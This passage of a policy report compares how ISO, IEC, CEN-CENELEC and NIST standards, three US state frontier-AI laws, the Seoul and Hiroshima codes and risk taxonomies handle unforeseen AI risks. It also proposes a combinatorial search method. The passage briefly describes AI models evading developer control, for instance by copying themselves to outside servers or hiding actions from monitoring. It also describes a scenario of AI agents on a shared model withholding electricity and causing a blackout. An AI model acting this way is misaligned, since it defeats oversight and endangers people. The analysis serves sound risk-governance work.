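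One annex lists objectives that an organisation might adopt for its AI systems, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. ISO defines risk in relation to objectives, so if the voice-cloning company adopts safety as an objective and understands it to cover the public, it has to consider the defrauded grandparents. The annex only partly solves the problem, because the company is free not to adopt that objective.

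Another annex lists risk sources, such as complex environments, hardware faults, problems in a system's life cycle, lack of transparency, and technology that is not ready for its intended use. Most of these could make a system work badly or make it hard to oversee. The voice-cloning tool could have none of these problems and still be useful to fraudsters. The Code's list of sources fits general-purpose models better because it begins with what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

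ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is the only AI standard in this group that auditors certify companies against. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), which compares such standards with company safety frameworks, points out that risk management is only one component of a management system. A certificate therefore covers much more than risk management.

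ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a defined process for identifying risks to its AI objectives. The company must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and keep records of the results. A separate clause requires it to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. That clause covers fraud victims, for example, whatever the company's objectives are.

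An auditor applying ISO/IEC 42001 could fault a company that had no process, skipped a scheduled reassessment or kept no records. It would be much harder to fault one that followed its process but overlooked a serious danger, because the standard does not set a minimum breadth for the search. The standard also requires repeated assessments to give consistent and comparable results, which is sensible for estimating known risks but may favour fixed checklists. Two groups brainstorming about the same model will produce different lists, and in an open-ended search that is a reason to use both groups.

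### The European standard for the AI Act

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the AI Act. Its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, appeared in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). In Germany, the public can comment on it until 11 November 2026.

The scope statement in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry, says the draft "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", almost word for word the opposite of ISO 31000's scope. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* says the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Throughout an AI system's life, its provider would identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor whether the controls work. The provider would also have to set objective criteria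 for which risks are acceptable, although the draft does not specify any acceptable levels. Under this standard, the voice-cloning company could not leave out the fraud victims because they did not affect its objectives.

Such a standard is meant to provide legal certainty. Under the AI Act, once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes a companion draft on quality management, meant to do the same for Article 17 of the Act. That companion, now EN 18286, is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

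The risk management draft also addresses AI systems, whereas Article 55 covers the general-purpose models those systems are built on. The draft would therefore help a bank's software supplier more than the developer of the model. Standards could become important for model developers, because Article 55 lets them rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard for their duties is published. Whoever writes that standard will have to decide how much of Measure 2.1's open-ended search to keep.

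### NIST's items on unanticipated risks

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has the most explicit provisions on unforeseen risks. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each consisting of short numbered statements of what an organisation should have in place.

Under MEASURE 3.1, an organisation should have approaches, staff and documentation to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". The voice-cloning company might assign someone to read each week's abuse reports and look for new patterns. The item gives "intended and actual performance in deployed contexts" as a basis for this work, which therefore relies largely on experience after release. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory must complete its search before the model goes on the market.

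Under MEASURE 3.2, an organisation should consider other ways of tracking a risk that is hard to assess with current techniques or has no metric yet. For example, the company cannot count the fraudulent calls its tool makes possible, but it can count the complaints that banks pass on. Under MEASURE 1.1, it should also document the risks it will not or cannot measure. OpenAI, as described earlier, tracks a capability only if the harm is measurable. NIST's approach is better for finding unlisted risks, because it at least keeps a record of dangers that nobody can yet measure.

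MANAGE 2.3 calls for organisations to follow procedures "to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk when it is identified". Suppose the company's staff find that cloned voices can pass the phone identity checks of several banks. If the company had prepared for such discoveries, it would already know who can restrict the tool and who should warn the banks. This preparation may make staff more willing to report risks, since people are discouraged from giving warnings when earlier ones led to no action, but it does not help anyone find the risks.

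Other items support the search less directly. MAP 5.2 calls for staff and practices for collecting feedback about unanticipated impacts from people outside the development team, and MEASURE 3.3 calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems. Safety testing under MEASURE 2.6, however, covers the risks "identified in the map function", which comes before testing. As with the Code's rules on testing, an organisation could follow this item without ever doing an open-ended examination of a model.

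NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select among its categories. A developer could therefore use the framework and omit MEASURE 3.1. An outsider could learn a good deal from the documentation that MEASURE 3.1 mentions, but no one is obliged to show it.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It lists twelve risks, including confident false statements by a model and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. The list covers only risks that already had evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile acknowledges that some risks of generative AI are unknown and therefore hard to evaluate. The list is most useful as a starting point, because a company that treated it as complete would be ignoring the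 framework's own items on unanticipated risks.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This could affect risk identification, because the framework relies on varied teams to find what one group would miss. According to the current text, a diverse team can help an organisation "identify existing and emergent risks". Diversity here covers disciplines and experience as well as demographics, so NIST could keep most of the advice in different words.

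NIST's more recent AI work has moved towards sectors and incidents. In April 2026 it proposed a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin that calls AI "super intelligence" ("SI"), summarises a workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists possible future work, including helping model developers prepare for incidents and improving how incident information is shared. This could strengthen the part of risk identification that starts from past incidents.

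### Where the standards do not fit frontier models

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature for each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems into three types. In some cases, experts have not agreed on an answer. In others, established risk management does not fit frontier AI. In the rest, the answer is known but companies do not apply it well. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose solutions or claim that their list is complete.

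They describe five problems with the identification stage but class only one as poor application, the neglect of affordances, deployment and human interaction with AI. A company could largely fix this by using the Code's list of sources or the generative AI profile, which both cover these topics.

Two problems relate more directly to the search for unlisted risks. Existing techniques capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly, and nobody has a systematic way to identify events that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues class both as cases where traditional risk management does not fit. If they are right, a developer could apply ISO 31000 and IEC 31010 perfectly and still be badly equipped to find unlisted risks. For unprecedented events, they want developers to work with foresight researchers, maintainers of incident databases, regulators and intergovernmental bodies.

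Engineers normally document safeguards while they identify risks, but many AI safeguards are recent and have little or no record in real use, whereas a safety valve has decades of data behind it. A team may therefore leave a risk off its list because it believes a filter already deals with it, even though nobody knows how often the filter fails. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends considering how controls might fail, but it cannot supply the missing data.

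The last of the five is timing, since many harms appear only after the developer's main assessment. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no standard method for listing everything that depends on a model, so the developer and its customers may both be unaware of some of these dependencies.

The 2025 comparison by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommends that a future standard on frontier AI require companies to explain how their process reliably finds known risks, allows for new ones and handles uncertainty. Companies that use red teaming would also have to explain what it contributes to identifying risks, as distinct from evaluating them. These requirements would be improvements, because an auditor could check the explanations. The comparison also recommends criteria for which risks fall within scope, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. Measurability is an awkward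 choice, because it would again keep poorly understood dangers off company lists. A standard could avoid this by applying such criteria only after the company has recorded every candidate risk.

Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC may take three to twelve, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A standard can therefore define a good search for risks, but a list of the risks to find would soon be out of date.

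| Text | On unforeseen risks | Binding? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Prompts on emerging risks, limits of knowledge and bias | No | No; guidelines only |
| IEC 31010 (2019) | Techniques for finding risks, some more open-ended than others | No | Only whether a company used a technique it names |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Annexes of AI objectives and risk sources; advice on where to look | No | No; guidance only |
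| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Repeated risk assessment, and assessment of impacts on people and society | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Yes, by certification; covers the process more than the breadth of the search |
| NIST framework (2023) | Identify and track unanticipated risks; follow procedures when one appears | No | Partly, if the organisation shares its documentation |
| NIST generative AI profile (2024) | Twelve known risks; acknowledges that others are unknown | No | Partly, against its suggested actions |
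| prEN 18228 (2026 draft) | Identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life | No; the final version could support compliance with the AI Act | Intended to be, through its requirements |

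## What other laws and voluntary codes ask for

Outside the EU, three American states have passed laws that bind frontier developers, and governments and companies have agreed on several voluntary codes. None of the state laws requires a developer to look beyond a short list of dangers. The voluntary codes are more open-ended, but they let each company decide how far to look, and nobody can penalise a company for not looking.

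### The closed list in three state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Springfield Business Journal describes as modelled on the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

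The duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI policy, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model "doing any of the following":

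- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definition almost word for word.

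The phrase "any of the following" closes the list, so a harm of any size counts only if the model's conduct fits one of the three descriptions. The earlier example, in which one fault in a model stops payments at several banks, would not count even if it cost billions, because malfunctioning is not one of the listed crimes and the model has not evaded anyone's control. A model that gave hospitals the wrong drug doses and killed 60 patients would probably not count either. A person who did this by mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but the laws list murder and assault, not manslaughter. The laws also do not explain how crimes that depend on a person's intent apply to a model, so a developer and an attorney general could disagree about cases like this.

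The state laws leave out some dangers that the EU Code specifies. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes a model's help to human attackers. The state laws seem to exclude an attack that a person directs from start to finish, however much the model contributes, because a human is supervising it. They also don't list large-scale manipulation of voters. The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up slowly, such as damage to the mental health of many chatbot users over several months.

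The list is less restrictive about how a listed harm comes about. It would be theft whether a model stole by impersonating a finance director on a video call or by a method nobody has tried yet. The laws don't define "evading the control" of a developer, so the phrase could cover an agent that copies itself to an outside server as well as one that hides its actions from monitoring. A developer that took the definition seriously would look for new routes to these three harms. But the risk still has to be "foreseeable", as in the EU definition, and the laws don't describe how to foresee it.

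There is a reasonable case for a closed list of risks, because these laws carry penalties and companies need to know in advance what the penalties are for. New York's legislators chose specific scenarios from the start. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill defined "critical harm" as an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, through scenarios such as the use of a biological weapon. But a law can also give fair notice without listing every danger if it specifies the steps companies must take to search for risks, as Measure 2.1 of the EU Code does.

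### What a framework has to contain

Each state requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the laws define as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The definition does not include identifying risks. The laws list ten topics that the framework must describe, and two of them use a form of the word "identify". One is the thresholds a developer uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the other is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The laws define both "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", so neither topic requires developers to look for other kinds of risk.

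Another of the ten topics could indirectly lead developers to search for a wider range of risks. Developers must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and both ISO 31000 and the NIST framework advise looking for emerging risks. New York requires this description "in detail", whereas California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" the topic. But in all three states a developer could describe a very modest approach, and any standard it adopted would be part of a framework that, by law, is about catastrophic risk.

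A company's own promises may matter more. In all three states, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer does not comply with its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. A company could therefore face a penalty if its framework promised an open-ended search before every release and the company skipped one. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework in California. The company could also argue that a search for risks outside the statutory definition is not part of the framework in the legal sense.

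From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted materials, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The law does not require companies to look for unlisted risks, so the auditor could not fault a company for failing to do so. But if the company had promised such a search, the auditor would be well placed to find out whether it took place.

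This arrangement is weak because it penalises companies that break promises but not companies that make none. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against promising to search for unknown risks, since nobody can prove that such a search is complete. There is also little to enforce at present, because Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

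### Warnings, incidents and changes to the list

The definition of catastrophic risk also affects who is protected when they report a danger. California protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Illinois has a similar rule. An engineer who warned a regulator about the payments failure would not qualify on the catastrophic risk ground and would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which both Acts leave in place.

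The incident reporting rules are slightly wider than the framework duties. Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model that injures even one person. The laws do not define "loss of control" either, so a report could describe behaviour nobody had predicted. Such reports would help anyone looking for new risks, but most of the evidence will stay with the authorities, because the states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

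California has no regular procedure for reconsidering its list. Starting by 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York and Illinois require annual reports, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, that include any recommended updates to the law, so officials there could propose a fourth kind of conduct.

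New York's new office for frontier AI can also adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could not change the statutory definition, but it could probably ask developers to report how they look for dangers the definition doesn't cover. This gives New York the easiest route of the three states to some form of open-ended duty without a new law.

### The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments

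At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks". Their commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), do not list those risks. The companies promise to identify, assess and manage risks, and to keep investing in their ability to do so. They also commit to current best practices, including internal and external red teaming for "severe and novel threats".

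"Novel threats" comes closer to an open-ended duty than anything in the state laws, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean threats that nobody has yet identified, or threats that are new because AI makes them possible, such as a pathogen designed with a model's help. A company can name that threat in advance and test for it without any exploration.

Most of the companies seem to have taken the narrower view, since the frameworks they later published cover so few categories of danger. The commitments may have encouraged this. Companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Such an assessment is difficult for a danger nobody has measured. The commitments do not require companies to record the risks they considered and left out, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company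 with a short list searched widely or did not search at all.

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 countries had already published in October 2023, is also voluntary. Its first action is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life. It then names risks that deserve attention in testing, including weapons, cyber attack, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, discrimination, and threats to democratic values. Another is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity, which describes the payments failure well. The second action covers the period after release and includes monitoring for emerging risks.

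The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting questionnaire for the Hiroshima code in February 2025. One question asks how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, including emerging ones, and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can therefore read a company's account of how it looks for risks, which the state laws do not require. However, the answers are voluntary and self-reported.

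### China's frameworks

TC260, a Chinese national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is guidance and does not bind companies by itself. It groups risks by origin, such as flaws in the technology and harms from its use, and the risks range from biased algorithms to loss of control over AI. It advises tracking AI research and applications closely to identify risks, but it does not set out a procedure for developers to search for risks it does not list.

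Chinese developers and researchers have written more detailed texts of their own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. Its list of risks includes misuse, such as the removal of safeguards, and accidents, such as a flaw in a widely used open model that could spread to many applications and make them all fail at once.

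Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks off their list because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's parameters makes these risks worse than they are for closed models. They promise that the list "will be updated as new risks emerge", but a risk needs supporting evidence to be added. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a risk only has to be possible to be a candidate.

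An evidence rule is harder to defend for open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict access when evidence arrives late, but, as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded. If evidence of a new danger appears after release, the developer can add that danger to the list for its next model but can do little about the current one. Tse and colleagues propose setting more cautious thresholds before release, which helps with dangers already on the list.

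### One search for several regimes

Among the texts for developers outside the EU, the Hiroshima code probably lists the widest range of dangers. The EU Code has more demanding requirements for how developers search for risks, which it sets out in a three-step process. The table compares how the state laws, the Hiroshima code and the EU Code treat four cases. Under the Seoul commitments, the treatment of all four would depend on whether the company considered the risk severe.

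| Case | California, New York, Illinois | Hiroshima code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a large cyberattack by themselves | Covered, if it could cause harm on the required scale | Named, as cyber attack | Specified risk |
| A person directs a large cyberattack with a model's help | Probably outside the definition | Named, as cyber attack | Specified risk |
| One fault in a model stops payments at several banks | Outside the definition | Named, as a chain reaction | Candidate risk, which the company may drop after analysis |
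| Isolated users come to depend on a chatbot and their mental health suffers | Outside the definition | Arguably covered, as a risk to individuals | Candidate risk, which the company may drop after analysis |

A company that operates under several of these regimes can run one search for all of them if it follows the EU procedure and uses the Hiroshima risks as additional prompts. It should then apply each legal definition separately to the full list of candidates, because the EU definition is narrower than the American ones in some respects. For example, a company might drop large-scale automated fraud from its EU list because a much weaker model could also commit it, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The state laws have no such condition. In California, fraud committed without meaningful human oversight would be a catastrophic risk if it could cause more than $1 billion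 in losses in a single incident.

The search would also have to cover models the company uses only internally. All three state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months. Under the EU Code, the full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, which could be months after the company's own staff and agents start using it.

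None of the state laws accepts compliance with the EU Code as a substitute for its own requirements. Illinois accepts compliance with equivalent rules, but only federal ones, and in California and New York federal rules can replace only the incident reporting duties. A company could still publish a single framework worldwide, but California's attorney general might then be able to enforce its EU promise to search for unlisted risks. Companies that want to avoid this can write a separate, narrower framework for the states. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for the California law separately from its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping the two apart is legal and may make each document clearer, but it also makes a wider search described only in the voluntary policy harder for a state to enforce.

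## Building a starting list from taxonomies and incident records

A developer that wants one search to serve several of these regimes usually starts with a seed list of candidate risks taken from published taxonomies, other companies' frameworks and records of past accidents. Unlikely risks belong on the list too, because later steps remove the weak candidates.

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that risk taxonomies and threat modelling are the two most established ways of identifying the risks of general-purpose AI. Threat modelling means working out who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. Taxonomies mainly help a company find risks missing from its own list, so a starting list needs a second stage in which staff combine its parts to identify new risks.

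### The MIT repository and the systemic-risk taxonomy

The obvious place to start is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it by copying risks out of documents that classify them. In April 2024 they searched a large academic database and seven preprint servers, which returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that ordered the remaining titles based on their earlier choices, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They have since added 31 more that other experts recommended.

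The resulting 74 documents contain 1,725 risks. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). In August 2026, the latest version the initiative listed was still version 4, from December 2025.

Slattery and colleagues classified the risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The voice-cloning fraud described earlier would count as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, and would fall under the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

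The team kept its sources' wording as far as possible. This preserves detail, but the same danger appears many times under different names, and a term such as "privacy" can refer either to a model that leaks its training data or to a government that spies on its citizens.

The repository also leaves out non-English documents and frameworks that cover only one sector or one type of risk. A company whose model mostly serves as a companion would have to add specialised lists, and Ziosi and colleagues note that these now exist for chatbots, mental health and deepfakes. The repository gives no likelihood or severity for any risk. About an eighth of its entries have no subdomain, because the original description was too thin or did not fit the team's definition of risk. Most of these are probably badly written, but some may be early attempts to describe something new, and anyone who filters by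 subdomain will miss them.

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) use the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so their taxonomy is narrower but suits the EU Code better. They found 1,781 academic documents, removed duplicates, and had three researchers independently screen the remaining 1,452. From a rapid reading of the 86 that qualified, they identified 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

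Their categories and the Code's examples differ enough that a company should use both. Two of the thirteen categories, failures of governance and lasting change to social structures and human relationships, have no counterpart among the dozen examples in the Code's Appendix 1.1. Public health, the first of the Code's five types of risk, is not among the thirteen. The Code's 37 sources of risk mostly concern the model and its immediate setting, whereas Uuk and colleagues include business and political pressures, such as advertising-driven business models and competition between countries.

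Uuk and colleagues describe what the literature contains without judging whether any of it is plausible, and they call their taxonomy a first version. They took some of their search terms from the AI Act, so the search was likely to return dangers that legislators already had in mind. The taxonomy is also not fully independent of the MIT repository, since Uuk and Slattery each co-wrote the other's paper.

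### What incident records leave out

Taxonomies list the problems experts expect, while incident records list those that have reportedly occurred. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the best known of these records, the AI Incident Database. Its examples include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, a facial recognition system leading to an innocent person's arrest, and a trading algorithm setting off a market "flash crash".

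Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They add later articles and lawsuits about an event to a single record, and separately file hazards that have not yet led to an event as "issues". They do not decide whether each allegation is true.

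The OECD runs an AI incident monitor that uses software to scan and sort news coverage. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* was an earlier attempt to find common ground among existing definitions, which matters when merging records from several databases.

Incident databases cannot contain events without precedent, and they also under-represent several kinds of harm that do have precedents, partly because of how they define near harms. If a warehouse robot swings its arm at a worker and a colleague cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and stops itself, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The Code's definition of a near miss is wide enough to include both. A developer's own logs of blocked requests and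 automatic shutdowns therefore contain warnings that the public database is likely to lack.

Another reason is that editors need a specific event or a traceable episode. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. If thousands of people slowly withdraw from their friends because they prefer a chatbot, there may be no specific event to record, and it is hard to show that any one of them would have been fine without the chatbot. Gradual pollution is also hard to record as an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which sorts the database's records in its AI Incident Tracker, found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, although both taxonomies list environmental harm. Because a data centre's annual emissions are not an event, this count is a poor measure of how much environmental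 damage AI does.

The records also overrepresent harms that are easy to see. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voice or images. Its *AI Incident Tracker* reports that most recent incidents attributed to malicious people are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and that very few are cyberattacks. Victims of a deepfake can show it to a journalist, but hacked companies often prefer to keep quiet. A developer that ranked risks by number of incidents would put cyberattacks near the bottom, and the breach at Hugging Face suggests this would be a mistake.

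The tracker's classifications add some uncertainty. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorted the 1,600 incidents into the repository's categories, and staff have spot-checked the results but not systematically validated them. A model limited to 24 subdomains will also put a new kind of harm into one of them, so someone looking for unlisted risks should read the reports that fit their category badly.

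Incident records are still worth using because they fill gaps in experts' lists of risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) extracted risks from model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models. It compared these risks with the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database, and found real-world harms that developers and researchers both tend to miss. Incident reports also tend to describe how a harm came about, which a taxonomy's one-line entry rarely does.

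### Merging the lists and recording where each entry came from

Once a team has collected its sources, it must turn several thousand overlapping phrases into one list. The work goes faster if staff first rewrite each entry in the same form, stating the source of the risk, what happens and who is harmed. "Voice cloning", "impersonation scams" and "synthetic media abuse" may then reduce to two risks, one in which a fraudster uses a cloned voice to deceive an older person by phone and another in which a fake recording of a candidate circulates before an election.

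Merging entries can make a list much shorter. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* reduced 37,401 mentions of risk in 64,116 model cards to 2,863 risks. But merging can also destroy information, so it is sensible to merge two entries only if the source, the event and the people harmed all match, and to keep the original wording so that someone can undo the merge.

Each entry needs a note of its source, including the date and version, because even well-kept sources become inconsistent with one another. For example, a page of the AI Incident Database describes the MIT classification as having 23 subdomains, but it now has 24.

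The origin also shows whether two sources are independent. Of the nine frameworks the MIT team added in version 4, one came from an analysis of 499 incidents involving generative AI and another from 135 incidents involving chatbots. A risk that appears in both the repository and the incident database may therefore go back to a single newspaper story, which a team that did not trace it would count as two pieces of evidence.

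For entries based on incidents, the note should record how certain the facts are. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty is unavoidable, including over causes, the extent of harm and the technical details of the system. Uncertainty is no reason to drop an entry at this stage, since even a false report can describe a harm that could happen.

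Some tools make merging easier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a website that shows risks, incidents and governance documents on the same subject side by side. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes using a language model to reclassify old records so that datasets sorted under different systems can be compared. Both save time by putting everything into one set of categories, which has the drawback already described.

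### Combining sources, settings and people

The merged list contains only risks that other people have written down. A team can look for others by recombining the elements of its entries. It lists the sources of risk in one column, the settings in which people use the model in a second, and the groups who could be harmed in a third, then takes one item from each column and asks whether anything could go wrong in that combination. Forecasters call this morphological analysis.

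The first column lists the Code's 37 sources of risk. If a team adds a column of ten settings, such as hospitals, ports and the electricity market, and a column of six groups of people, there are 37 × 10 × 6, or 2,220, combinations. Checking each for one minute would take 37 hours, about a week's work for one person.

However, many serious risks need two sources at once, and the 37 sources form 666 pairs, which would take 666 hours, or about four months, to work through. The team could instead pair only the Code's ten model tendencies with its thirteen affordances and circumstances, which leaves 130 pairs and 130 hours of work. This would miss risks that combine two capabilities, so the team should also try some of those pairs at random.

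Most combinations suggest no risk. For example, the combination of a tendency to invent facts, the electricity market and wild animals can be dismissed in seconds. But some are harder to dismiss, such as the combination of three of the Code's sources ("colluding" with other AI systems, access to critical infrastructure, and the number of business users) with the electricity market and people who depend on medical equipment at home.

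Suppose twenty power companies use AI agents, all built on the same model, to decide how much electricity to offer for the next evening. Together the companies can generate 56 gigawatts, and demand on a cold evening reaches 50. Each agent has learned that prices rise when supply is tight, so it declares one 250-megawatt unit unavailable. The agents never communicate, but because they share a model, they respond to the same weather forecast in the same way. They withhold 5 gigawatts in total, which leaves 1 gigawatt spare. Then a 1.2-gigawatt nuclear reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and the grid operator has to cut off thousands of homes, including some with patients on ventilators.

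Each company would see only one small unit out of service, which is normal. The model's developer is better placed to notice that all twenty rely on the same system, if it knows who its business customers are and what they use the model for.

The existing lists cover the parts of this scenario only separately. The MIT subdomain for multi-agent risks mentions collusion and cascading failures without naming a sector. Uuk and colleagues have separate entries for reliance on a few dominant models, overreliance on AI in critical sectors, and AI that trades. The flash crash in the incident database is perhaps the closest precedent, but its effects were financial and it did not cause a power outage.

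Once a team has one good combination, it can find more by changing a single element. If it replaces collusion with "mis-coordination", another of the Code's sources, the agents might all switch plants off at the same moment because they expect the price to fall. If it replaces electricity with medicine, wholesalers' agents might hold back antibiotics to wait for a shortage. These risks need different safeguards. For example, a competition authority might stop collusion, but mis-coordination would not break its rules.

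The resulting log might look like this:

| Candidate risk | Origin | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters clone a relative's voice to ask for money | Slattery and colleagues, subdomain on fraud; incident records | Merged two entries with the same method and victims |
| Isolated users come to depend on a chatbot and their health suffers | Slattery and colleagues, subdomain on overreliance; the Code's example of public mental health | Merged, and noted that incident records are a poor guide |
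| Human relationships change in ways that nobody can reverse | Uuk and colleagues | Kept, but marked as too vague to analyse without a setting |
| Agents hold back electricity and cause a blackout | Combination of three of the Code's sources with the electricity market | Added as new, with the flash crash as the nearest precedent |

The method can produce only combinations of items that someone has put in the columns, so it is good at finding new routes to familiar harms but poor at finding new kinds of harm. The blackout, for example, is a familiar harm with a new cause. The team's choice of settings and groups matters as much as the Code's list of sources. If nobody had thought of people on ventilators, the team might have treated the blackout as an inconvenience.

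### How many taxonomies, how long a list, and whether to share it

The evidence on overlap suggests that it would be a mistake for a company to save effort by adopting only one taxonomy, even a respected one. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and that even the broadest covered only 20. More than three quarters dealt with the safety and limitations of AI systems, but only 7 per cent, or about five, dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting, and only two dealt with the welfare of AI systems.

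If a company picked three of the 74 documents at random, the chance that at least one covered multi-agent risks would be about 19 per cent. With ten documents it would be about 53 per cent. Companies do not choose at random, but even a careful one would look for recent documents on agents only if it already suspected that interacting agents were a problem.

Using the whole MIT repository avoids this problem. However, Slattery and colleagues drew up the subdomains from the documents they reviewed, adjusting them until the relevant risks fitted, so the overlap figures show how much each framework omits compared with the others but cannot show what all of them omit. Slattery and colleagues expect new kinds of risk to emerge where their domains meet, for example when language models control robots. They also suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. That is a good way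 to catch omissions, but a team that stopped there would be working from a closed list again.

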